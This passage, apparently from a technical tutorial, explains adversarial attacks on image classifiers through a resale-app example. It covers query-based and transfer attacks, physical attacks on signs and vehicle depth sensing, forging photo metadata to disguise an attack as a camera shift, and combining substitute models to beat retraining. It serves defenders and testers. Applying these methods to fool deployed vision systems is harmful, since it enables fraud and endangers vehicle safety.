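To change the answer, the coin tosses would have to produce a shift about 29 times the typical one, which for practical purposes never happens. With $n$ pixel values and weights of size $w$, the ratio of the computed shift to the random one is

$$\frac{n\,w\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}\,w\,\varepsilon}=\sqrt{n}$$

The ratio is about 55 for this photo and about 390, the factor given earlier, for one with 150,528 pixel values. The weights and the budget cancel, so a smaller budget reduces both changes by the same factor and leaves the attacker's advantage over chance the same. If the weights differ in size, the ratio is lower because fewer pixels account for most of the effect.

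In a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method is exact because the gradient is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The researchers argue that deep networks also behave almost linearly, because engineers build them largely from linear pieces to make them easier to train. When they shifted an image of a digit steadily along the attack direction, the network's class scores changed almost linearly and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, which suggests that adversarial examples fill broad regions.

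### What the linear account leaves unexplained

The example assumes a margin of 0.5, and a classifier with a margin of 5 would have been safe. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that more pixels do not by themselves make a classifier more fragile. If a photo has four times as many pixel values with the same kind of weights, the computed shift in the score is four times as large, but so is the typical margin. They enlarged the handwritten digits from 28 to 200 pixels square and retrained a linear classifier. Its error rate on ordinary digits was 2.7% at both sizes, and about the same change per pixel fooled it on 99% of the digits at either size.

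The objection removes the step from "many inputs" to "small margin", which the linear account needs. It doesn't affect the $\sqrt{n}$ ratio, which compares computed changes with random ones. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) partly restores the missing step by proving that in many common networks the sum of the absolute gradient entries grows as $\sqrt{n}$. Multiplying that sum by $\varepsilon$ gives the linear estimate of how much the one-step attack raises the loss. However, the proof covers networks with their random starting parameters, before training.

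Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, so the computed attack has to turn the black half grey and finally white, at which point the image belongs to the other class. Linearity alone therefore does not make a classifier vulnerable. Even on the digits, the perturbation that fools a linear model is easy to see and looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the one that fools GoogLeNet looks like fine noise. Tanay and Griffin propose instead that adversarial examples arise when a boundary separates the training images well but runs very close to them, tilted along directions in which ordinary images hardly vary.

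Deep networks also depart measurably from the linear picture. Mądry and colleagues found that as the budget grew, successful perturbations lined up less with the gradient at the original photo, and some pointed partly against it. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 photos. They searched for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. In an ordinary network, even the change needed to reach the boundary in the fiftieth direction was hard to see. This fits the claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions.

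But the decision boundaries were curved, and they curved more strongly near adversarial examples than between ordinary photos. Networks trained on adversarial examples had flatter boundaries that lay farther from the photos. A flat boundary evidently does little harm if it is far enough from the photo, but this doesn't explain why ordinary training puts the boundary so close.

Salvatore's group still call the origins of adversarial examples mysterious, but propose that they arise because a network's classes, the sets of images it assigns to each label, are far too large. Starting from random noise, they adjusted images until an ordinary network assigned them to a given class with more than 90% probability. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photos of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20. If each class fills nearly the whole space, every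 photo is close to every class. Across 18 networks, those whose classes varied in fewer directions also had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, and it doesn't explain what in training makes the classes so large.

### Attacks without the parameters

The counterfeiter may not have a copy of the app's model, and can't compute the gradient directly without one. If the app reports probabilities, the counterfeiter can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and lowering one pixel value at a time and comparing the answers. This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-sized photo. Changing many pixels at once in random patterns gives a rougher estimate with fewer queries. If the app reports only the winning class, the counterfeiter can start from a real photo of a bottle and blend it step by step towards the handbag, keeping only the changes that the app still classifies as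 "bottle". Lowd and Meek's spammer worked from the same kind of yes-or-no answers.

The attacker can instead run PGD on a substitute, a private imitation of the app's classifier, and rely on the resulting input fooling the app too, which is called transfer. The attacker can label the substitute's training photos with the app's answers. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to different models learning similar weights from similar data. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The group also averaged the predictions of twelve networks that differed only in their random settings during training. An attack computed on one network made the ensemble misclassify 87.9% of the digits, compared with 91.1% for an attack computed on all twelve.

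An attack computed on a substitute network is much less effective if the substitute is a poor match for the target. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacks, and it classified 87.3% of ordinary photos correctly, but only 50.0% after seven steps of PGD computed on the network itself. Its accuracy was 64.2% when they computed the attack on a second network trained in the same way. It was 86.0% when they used an ordinarily trained network of the same design, so that attack had almost no effect.

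### Attacks through a camera

All of this assumes the attacker can set exact pixel values. If the resale app accepted only photos taken live with its own camera function, the counterfeiter would have to put the perturbation into the physical scene, where lighting, blur and the camera's processing might erase it.

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether it would survive. They computed attacks on Inception v3, printed the clean and altered images side by side on an office printer, and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone. The photographer held the phone by hand in normal indoor light, without controlling the angle or distance carefully. Software cut the images out of each photo with the help of printed QR codes and gave them to the classifier. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images, so the percentages have a sampling error of up to about five points. These are the results for a budget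 of 16/255:

| Attack | Correct on altered files | Correct on photos of altered prints | Correct on photos of clean prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The crudest attack, which takes only one step, survived printing and photographing best, with its effect almost unchanged, while the attack that had been nearly perfect in digital form lost most of its effect. The researchers suggest that attacks with many steps rely on finer patterns, which printing and photographing destroy. Choosing images on which the digital attack had succeeded with high confidence did not always help. With such images, the model's accuracy on the photographed prints fell to 5.1% for the one-step attack but rose to 60.0% for the ordinary many-step attack. In separate digital tests,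 changes of brightness and contrast undid few attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the finer ones. The researchers also showed printed images to a phone app running a different model, and it misclassified some of them.

They had made no attempt to prepare the attack for the camera, and later attackers did. The usual method is to simulate many random camera conditions $T$, such as angles, distances and lighting, and to maximise the average loss over all of them:

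$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(\theta,T(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) applies this method to traffic signs, using near-infrared light, which cameras detect but people cannot see. Outdoors, the attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario, and attacks computed for one classifier also worked on others. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports close to 80% success for patches along the edge of a sign when the attacker has access to the model. Its physical tests used signs printed on A4 paper, which are much smaller than real ones.

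Some recent physical attacks target distance estimates instead of class labels. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and software matches each point in one picture to the same point in the other. The closer the object, the larger the sideways shift between the pictures. Suppose a shift of 12 pixels means a distance of 10 metres. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match just as well, and those mean distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

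The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a real vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small, well-placed pattern could be enough. The announcement gives no success rates. Repeating a pattern does not always work. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simply repeated pattern still led to a nearly correct estimate, 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7, and the attack needed an optimised pattern. An attacker who can touch the camera doesn't need a pattern on the object. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a commercial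 stereo camera that, with a scratch on one lens, measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away.

Rampazzi points out that stripes can cause the same error without an attacker, since a fence may have them too. Her team changed the matching software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong distance, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. She describes this as fixing the root cause "instead of just adding more data on it".

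## New camera phones: measuring a natural shift, repairing it and telling it from an attack

Adding data is usually the right repair when the phones change. In *Deep Learning*, a set of slides on why neural networks are still not robust, Nicholas Carlini lists ways to improve them, including one he states three times: "Train on the distribution shift you care about". For the resale app, that means training on labelled photos from the new phones. Before retraining, the company has to establish that the new phones caused the drop in accuracy. Afterwards, it has to check that the new model handles their photos.

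### Measuring and repairing the drop

The procedure has five steps:

1. Group recent uploads by phone model and software version, and draw a random sample from each group.
2. Have staff label the sampled photos without seeing the model's answers.
3. Compare the current model's accuracy across the groups.
4. Set some of the labelled new-phone photos aside, and retrain on the others together with the older training photos.
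5. Test the new model on the photos set aside, and on held-back photos from old phones.

The sample has to be random because user complaints consist mostly of errors. All photos of one listing should be in the same set, either training or test, or the model may pass the test by recognising a handbag from the training set. The last step includes the old phones because retraining on photos from new phones can lower accuracy on photos from old ones.

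Suppose the model gets 92% of photos from old phones right and 84% of photos from new ones. When a tenth of all photos come from new phones, the overall accuracy is

$$0.9\times92\%+0.1\times84\%=91.2\%$$

By the time new phones supply half the photos, overall accuracy has fallen to 88%, although accuracy on each kind of phone has not changed. If retraining raises accuracy on photos from new phones to 91% and leaves it at 92% for old ones, overall accuracy recovers to 91.5%.

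All of these figures come from samples. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ random photos has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 labelled photos from each kind of phone, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points for the old phones and 1.2 for the new. The gap of 8 points has a standard error of 1.4, so the true gap probably lies between 5 and 11 points, and the company can be confident that the drop is real. After the repair, the remaining gap of one point (91% against 92%) is smaller than its standard error, so the company can't be confident that the repair is complete.

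Sampling photos separately by phone type matters most early on. If new phones supplied a tenth of uploads and the company labelled 1,000 photos drawn from all uploads, only about 100 would come from new phones, and the standard error of the accuracy on those would be 3.7 points. Overall accuracy would have dropped by 0.8 points since the new phones came out, which is less than the sampling error of a monthly test on 1,000 photos.

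A gap in accuracy between phones may also come from what people photograph rather than from the cameras. If people with new phones sell more handbags, and handbags are harder to classify than bottles, accuracy on new phones will be lower even if the photos are just as good. Comparing accuracy within each class removes some of this problem, and photographing the same items with both phones removes nearly all of it. *An AI-powered smartphone application for universal and standardized reading and interpretation* used the second method for three types of COVID-19 test strip. The researchers photographed the same strips with several phones and found no evidence that the choice of phone systematically affected accuracy.

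Pairing also makes better use of the labels. Suppose staff photograph 1,000 items with both phones, and the model gets 110 of them right only on the old phone and 30 right only on the new one. The gap is again 8 points, but its standard error is 1.2 points instead of 1.4. Even with pairing, very small samples are uninformative. In *Leveraging Deep Learning to Address Diagnostic Challenges with Insufficient Image Data*, a model scored 93.3% on one phone and 100% on two others, but each phone had read only 30 strips, so the difference was just two strips.

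### Similar accuracy, different answers

In the paired example, the model is right on one phone and wrong on the other for 140 of the 1,000 items. If those 140 had been split evenly, 70 each way, the two phones would have had the same accuracy, and comparing accuracies would not have revealed the 140 differences.

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2021), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues found almost exactly this, using nearly the same classes as the imaginary app: water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks. They mounted five phones facing a monitor and kept daylight out with curtains. The monitor showed pictures from a collection of 1,537, and apps on the phones ensured that every phone photographed the same ones. A single network, MobileNetV2, classified the photos.

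The network's accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone. But for 14% to 17% of the images, it was correct on at least one phone and clearly wrong on at least one other. The researchers call this share the model's instability. Adding a sixth phone could raise this share but not lower it. Answers can differ even between photos from one phone. A Samsung Galaxy S10 that nobody touched took two photos of a water bottle a second apart, and the network labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle".

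To find the causes, they varied one thing at a time:

| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (three settings) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| Image processing (two programs) | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| Processor and operating system | not compared | 0.6% |

Image processing here means the steps that turn a sensor's raw readings into a picture, such as correcting colours and removing noise. Phones do not give outsiders full access to these steps, so the researchers processed raw photos with two desktop programs, Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick. The 14.1% therefore shows how much difference processing can make, but it doesn't measure how much of the difference between real phones comes from processing. The small effect in the last row vanished when the researchers used PNG files instead of JPEG files, so it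 apparently came from the way some phones decode JPEGs.

They then fine-tuned the network, which means they continued its training on new data. Besides the usual loss, they penalised the network for treating two versions of a photo differently:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_\theta(x')\rVert_2$$

Here $x'$ is the second version, $h_\theta$ is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers trained the network on Samsung photos and measured its instability, which is how often its answers for Samsung and iPhone photos differed. Fine-tuning without the penalty left instability at about 7%. Instability was lowest, at 3.9%, when $x'$ was the iPhone's photo of the same picture. Using ten iPhone photos per class gave 4.2%. With no iPhone photos, random changes to colour, contrast and compression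 reduced instability to 4.5%, under a slightly different penalty.

Cidon and colleagues report an overall reduction in instability of about 75%, which seems to be measured from the untuned network's roughly 15%. If so, ordinary fine-tuning achieved more than half of the reduction, and the penalty removed a little under half of the remaining instability. The result with ten photos per class is the useful one for the app, because the company could collect that many on the day a phone goes on sale.

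### Larger drops and partial repairs

Other studies have found much bigger differences between devices. *Machine Learning Models for Indoor Positioning Using Bluetooth RSSI and Video Data* describes an image network that locates a phone inside a building. A version trained only on data from a Google Pixel was 92% accurate on the Pixel and 73% accurate on a Xiaomi Redmi. *A convenient method for the accurate identification of Citri Reticulatae Pericarpium*, a study of dried tangerine peel, describes a classifier trained on iPhone photos. It scored 56.2% on photos from a Xiaomi phone and 52.5% on photos from a Vivo. Adapting it with five labelled photos per class raised these scores to 75.4% and 73.2%. That is a large gain for 20 photos, but the classifier still got about a quarter of the photos wrong. A small first batch of photos from a new phone may therefore be enough to show that retraining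 helps but too small to fix the problem fully.

Sometimes part of the shift comes from how software handles the image file. The network in *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) was trained on Samsung photos to estimate the cloudiness of water, but the Huawei photos it received were rotated by 90 degrees. Rotating them back only cut the average error from 7.0 to 6.5 units, so most of the shift had another cause. Checking the orientation first is still worthwhile because it needs no labels.

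Standardising the images can do far more. *Potentials and limitations in the application of Convolutional Neural Networks* tested classifiers of mosquito wings on images from a device not used in training. When the images were only resized, accuracy fell by 62% to 75%, depending on the training device. With full preparation, which included removing the background and aligning the wing, it fell by 2% to 8%.

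A company that controls the camera can also change how it takes the picture. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed each scene with several camera settings and kept the photo the model was most confident about. They tested this on an earlier collection of photos and a new one of 192,000, taken under varied lighting and settings. They report accuracy gains of up to 47.58% without changing the model. They argue that methods which only alter the model struggle with badly exposed images. In an overexposed photo, some detail is lost before the model receives it. But choosing the most confident answer would be risky for the resale app, because computed attacks often make a model very confident in a wrong answer.

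Adjusting a threshold is the repair that takes the least work, but it can fail completely. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve detectors of AI-generated images on 9,115 real phone photos. With thresholds set on older generated images, several detectors wrongly flagged at most 11% of the real photos. When the researchers set the thresholds by the same rule on recent generated images, those detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing another, so it can't help much if real and generated photos receive similar scores. On the recent images, even the best detector separated the two only slightly better than guessing. The researchers did not retrain the detectors, so the result is evidence only against recalibrating without retraining.

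A large dataset can still contain very few photos from new phones. Of the 935,399 photos in their collection, only 212 come from phones known to have been released in 2021 or later. *Deepfakes* (2025) tested detectors on some newer phones and found that most lost accuracy on raw photos from the iPhone 13 and 15 Pro.

Accuracy can also fall while the camera stays the same. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a review of automatic wildlife cameras, reports that classifiers at fixed sites get worse as the vegetation behind the animals changes. In one comparison, models lost about a quarter of their accuracy on images from cameras that were not in their training data. The exceptions had been trained on images from many places, and some of these models passed field checks at hundreds of new stations. A model trained on images from a fixed camera learns the scenery along with the animals,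 just as a classifier might learn the furniture in a few sellers' living rooms.

### Telling a shift from an attack

A drop in accuracy is not enough to tell whether new phones or a counterfeiter caused it. Four questions help tell these causes apart, but the counterfeiter can fake some of the answers.

| Question | New phones | Counterfeiter | Can the attacker hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input? | Ordinary sellers | Someone who gains from a particular mistake | Partly, by using many accounts |
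| Does the choice depend on the model? | No | Yes | Largely, since the company sees only the uploads |
| Do errors follow a device or date? | Yes | Only by chance or by design | Yes, with forged device data and well-timed uploads |
| Does the problem return after a successful retraining? | Only when something else changes | Yes, once the attacker adapts | Only by waiting |

The device record is the easiest of these signs to fake. Phones write their make and model into each photo file, in a block of data called EXIF, and von Stryk and Keuper point out that people can copy or forge it. The counterfeiter could label all the altered photos as coming from the newest phone and upload them in the week that phone goes on sale. When the company compared results by phone model, the attack would then look like a natural shift.

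The sensor itself is harder to imitate. Its pixels differ slightly in sensitivity, which leaves a faint pattern in every photo. Modern processing adds patterns that all phones of one model share, but *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (2026) found that the individual phone's pattern is still present. The method requires a known set of candidate phones, as well as the phone's model and software version. So the company would have to hold earlier photos from the seller's phone. Even with a match, someone could have altered the photo after it was taken.

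A better check is to buy the new phone and photograph the company's own stock, because the counterfeiter has no influence over those photos. If the model also drops to 84% on them, the phone is enough to explain the loss. If it stays at 92%, the loss comes from something else about the sellers' uploads, which might be an attack or worse lighting at home.

The kinds of mistakes also help distinguish a new camera from an attack. A new lens will probably cause several kinds of error, while the counterfeiter needs handbags filed as bottles. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a camera that makes leather look shinier might also cause handbags to be filed as bottles, and an attacker can add decoys that produce other errors. But the fraud only works if some handbags are filed as bottles, and the attacker can't hide those from a person who looks at the photos.

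Recurring errors don't always indicate an attack, because natural shifts also come back. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* describes medical models whose performance may fall in steps as each new group of devices arrives, and recover after a validated update. Its curves are illustrative, not measured, but the app would follow the same pattern every autumn. Errors are more suspicious when they come from the same phone and software and return soon after a retraining that passed its tests. An attacker can avoid this suspicion by waiting for the next phone launch, but would lose months of sales.

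A random sample is also a poor way to find an attack. If 50 of 20,000 uploads are counterfeits with altered photos, a sample of 1,000 will contain two or three of them, and overall accuracy will hardly change. The company needs a different sample, drawn from items the model filed as bottles and weighted towards accounts with expensive or frequent sales.

### One problem or two?

The comparison so far treats shift and attack as separate problems. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that small adversarial perturbations and errors on randomly corrupted images have the same underlying cause. Take a photo that the model gets right, and make many copies with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel value. If the model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the copies, and its decision boundary is flat,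 the distance from the original photo to the nearest error is

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

$\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\mu$, about −2.33 for 1%. If noise with standard deviation 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original photo. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 photo is 5.54 from the original, since random changes mostly point in directions that don't lead toward an error.

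Real boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues used PGD to search for the nearest errors of several networks. Most lay at about the distance the formula predicts. One exception was the digit network that Mądry's group had trained on attacks, which resisted small perturbations but was no better than usual in noise. Ford and colleagues also apply a theorem showing that, whatever the shape of the boundary, at least half of the noisy copies must have an error within the distance $d$. A model that sometimes fails on noise is therefore open to small attacks on noisy photos. The theorem doesn't cover the clean photo, for which the evidence is experimental.

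Random pixel noise is a long way from a new phone. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested how far robustness to artificial changes carries over to unmodified photos, using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. More accurate models tend to do better everywhere, so the researchers first removed that effect. From 78 ordinary models they estimated $\beta$, the accuracy on the shifted photos that one would expect from a given accuracy on the usual test. They then counted only the excess, which they call effective robustness:

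$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{accuracy on shifted photos}-\beta(\text{accuracy on the usual test})$$

One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. Among models with non-standard training methods or data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to simulated corruptions such as blur and fog, and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. Knowing how well a model resisted attacks therefore barely helped predict how it would cope with new photos.

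Training on larger and more varied image collections was the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. In the best case, it shrank the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while one network trained on 300 million images did not improve. The content of the extra images seems to matter more than their number. OpenAI's CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images, became known for coping with drawings and sketches. According to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a version of CLIP trained only on natural photos lost much of this advantage over an ordinary ImageNet model.

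These results conflict less than they appear to. Ford and colleagues study changes that leave a photo nearly the same, while ImageNetV2 consists of entirely different photos. Taori and colleagues also tested neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. On those frames, the models trained on attacks did show effective robustness, averaging 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on the other. But these models had lost so much ordinary accuracy that, on average, they still did worse on the frames than comparable models without such training.

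The disagreements between phones that Cidon and colleagues measured resemble the video frames. On most images where the phones led to different answers, the network had low confidence in both the right answer and the wrong one, as one would expect near a decision boundary. Adding random noise during fine-tuning reduced the instability to about 5%, even though noise looks nothing like the difference between two phones. Part of the trouble with new phones therefore has the same source as adversarial examples.

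Training on attacks may not help with a consistent change in colour or contrast. In tests by Ford and colleagues, a network trained on attacks did better than an ordinary one on noise and blur, but on the strongest reduction in contrast it got only 55.3% right, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. If next year's phones have flatter contrast, training on attacks could make the app worse at handling their photos.

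In theory, too, training on attacks can either help or hurt under natural shift. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show for linear models that it can increase reliance on misleading cues, such as a background that happens to go with a class. The model then does worse when the background changes. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find that training on perturbed data can reduce this reliance if the misleading cue is only moderately common in the training data and the budget limits each input value separately. They tested this on synthetic data, so it is unclear which case applies to photos of handbags.

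*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on ordinary retraining. It followed 231 models through fine-tuning on ordinary images. On Caltech-256, a set of photos in 256 classes, clean accuracy climbed to about 90%. Robust accuracy against PGD with a budget of 1/255 rose to about 25% early on and then fell to about 10%. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested them on others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose along with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that different mechanisms are at work in the two cases. The experiments used different datasets, which weakens the comparison a little, but the results are what we would expect if more ordinary training helps with natural shifts and does nothing against attacks.

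### Ordinary photos chosen to fool a model

Some inputs have features of both a natural shift and an attack. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 unmodified photos, called ImageNet-A. They downloaded a much larger number and discarded those that a standard network, ResNet-50, classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly photos, for instance, they kept 80, though they could have chosen hundreds more. The photographers were not trying to fool a classifier, but the researchers used one to select the photos.

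Networks that were not used to select the photos also misclassified most of them. DenseNet-121 got about 2% right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually score above 90% on standard photos of the same classes. Training on attacks raised one network's accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 1.31% to 2.69%, and lowered its accuracy on standard photos from 89% to 82%.

Better general-purpose models made much faster progress. Taori and colleagues found that among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point on the standard test came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 86.9% on ImageNet-A for Meta's vision network of the same name. In this respect ImageNet-A behaved like a natural shift. The researchers had chosen the photos once, against one network, and the set stayed fixed while models improved.

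An attacker would again select the photos that each new model gets wrong, as in Goodfellow's test set attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that attackers who reuse natural errors don't need to compute perturbations. DINOv3 still gets about 13% of ImageNet-A wrong, and an attacker would keep those photos.

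## Testing whether a retrained model still fails under attack

After retraining its model on photos from the new phones, the resale company knows the model's clean accuracy on each kind of phone. The company has to attack the retrained model to learn whether it still fails under attack.

To test whether a retrained model still fails under attack, a team can replay the altered photos that fooled the old version, recompute an attack such as PGD on the new version, or train substitute models and check whether attacks computed on them also fool the retrained model.

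| Test | Model on which the attack is computed | What a low success rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The old version | These particular files have stopped working |
| Recomputed attack | The new version | This attack finds few errors within the budget |
| Transfer | Substitutes for the new version | An attacker with similar substitutes will seldom succeed |

The recomputed and transfer tests should start from the same ordinary photos as the replay test and use the same budget. The company should leave out photos that the new version gets wrong unaltered, and should also try random noise of the same size, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. It must also keep the replayed files out of the new training data, or the test will only measure how well the model has learned them.

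### Why passing the replay test proves little

A replay test is easy to run because the files already exist and nobody has to compute a gradient. Suppose the company replays 500 of the counterfeiter's old photos and none of them fools the new version. If they are a fair sample of the old attacks, probably fewer than 0.6% of such attacks would still succeed. This figure applies only to a counterfeiter who keeps uploading old files. Lowd and Meek's encouraging result for retrained spam filters seems to have come from a test of this kind.

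Write $\theta_{\text{new}}$ for the new version's parameters and $\delta_{\text{old}}$ for the perturbation that fooled the old version. Since $\delta_{\text{old}}$ is one of the changes the budget allows,

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta_{\text{new}},x+\delta,y)\;\ge\;L(\theta_{\text{new}},x+\delta_{\text{old}},y)$$

A replay test runs the new version of the model on perturbations computed against the old version. High loss on these inputs proves that the new version is still vulnerable, but low loss doesn't limit how much damage an attack recomputed against the new version could do. The same is true of perturbations computed on a substitute model, since a replay test is a transfer test in which the old version is the substitute.

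The linear classifier from earlier shows how large the gap can be. Its weights were all the same size, the handbag photo scored 0.5, and the attack computed with a budget of 8/255 lowered that score by 0.96. Now suppose the company retrains on fresh photos. A share $p$ of the weights keep their sign and the rest flip, while the handbag photo still scores 0.5. At each weight that kept its sign, the old perturbation still lowers the score. At each weight that flipped, it now raises the score. The total shift is

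$$\big(p-(1-p)\big)\times0.96=(2p-1)\times0.96$$

| Weights that keep their sign | Replayed attack lowers the score by | Replayed attack succeeds? | Recomputed attack lowers the score by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | yes | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.58 | yes | 0.96 |
| 70% | 0.39 | no | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0 | no | 0.96 |

The replayed attack stops working when fewer than about 76% of the weights keep their sign. At 70%, the new version passes the replay test on this photo but is exactly as vulnerable as before to an attack recomputed from the new signs. The recomputed attack's strength depends on the number and size of the weights, which retraining has not changed. A counterfeiter who can't recompute the attack could instead enlarge the old one. At 70%, raising the budget from 8/255 to 11/255 increases the replayed shift to 0.53, which is enough for the attack to succeed.

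### Networks trained on separate halves of a dataset

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to retraining on entirely new data. They split the 60,000 training images of the MNIST handwritten digits into two non-overlapping halves and trained small networks on each half. Each network misclassified about 2% of ordinary test digits. The researchers then looked for the smallest changes that would make each network misclassify the test digits, and gave the altered digits to the other networks.

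The minimal changes had an average size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also tried the same changes enlarged to 0.1. These are the error rates for attacks computed on one network from the first half:

| Network tested | Error, original size | Error, enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| The same network | 100% | 100% |
| A network of another shape, trained on the same half | 26.2% | 98% |
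| A network of the same shape, trained on the other half | 5.9% | 43% |
| The network from the other half, with random noise instead of the attack | 2.4% | 2.7% |

In a replay test with the changes at their original size, only 5.9% of the altered digits fooled the network trained on the other half of the data, compared with 2.4% for noise. But an attack computed for that network fooled it on every digit, with changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, compared with 0.062 for the first network. Training on 30,000 entirely different images made old attacks much less effective but new ones no harder to find, so the replay test alone would have been falsely reassuring.

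Part of the drop comes from how the researchers made the attacks. A search for the smallest successful change stops just across the decision boundary, so a network with a slightly different boundary can still classify the image correctly. Enlarging the change raised the error from 5.9% to 43%, while noise of the same size caused only 2.7%. For attacks transferred from the second half to the first, the error rose from 8.2% to 27%. Szegedy and colleagues conclude that the examples stay hard for a network trained on separate images, "although their effectiveness decreases considerably".

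The experiment used small networks that read digits, and both halves of the data came from the same collection, so it included no natural shift. A monthly update that keeps most of the training photos should change a model less than replacing the whole training set does, so old attacks on the app should lose effectiveness more slowly than the attacks in this experiment did.

### Retraining as a defence

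If replayed attacks lose strength, a company might retrain its model as a defence and keep the new parameters secret. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, tested this idea on the system that scans Gmail attachments for malicious software. In that system, a neural network called Magika identifies each file's type so that the right specialised scanner examines it. Google had published Magika with its parameters, and Gmail ran the same version, so an attacker could compute attacks directly on the model in use.

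The researchers measured how much it would help if Gmail ran a separately trained copy instead. They used 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 file types that Magika then recognised. Attacks with direct access to the model succeeded about 90% of the time when they changed ten bytes per file. The success rate was 35% when the researchers computed the attack on one substitute model, which differed from the target in its random starting values and the order of its training data.

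That reduction is real, but it depends on the attacker having only one substitute. The researchers also trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once. Even one extra model raised the success rate noticeably, and with more it climbed back towards that of a direct attack.

The linear example makes it clear why extra substitutes help so much. Suppose each of the attacker's substitutes has the same sign as the app's model at 70% of the weights, and the substitutes' mistakes are independent of each other. An attack computed on one of them shifts the score by 0.39 and fails. With three substitutes, the attacker can use the sign that at least two of them share, which is correct with probability

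$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784$$

The attack now shifts the score by 0.55 and succeeds. With five substitute models, it gets the correct sign 84% of the time and shifts the score by 0.65. Real substitutes trained on similar data share some of their mistakes, so each additional one will help less than it does here.

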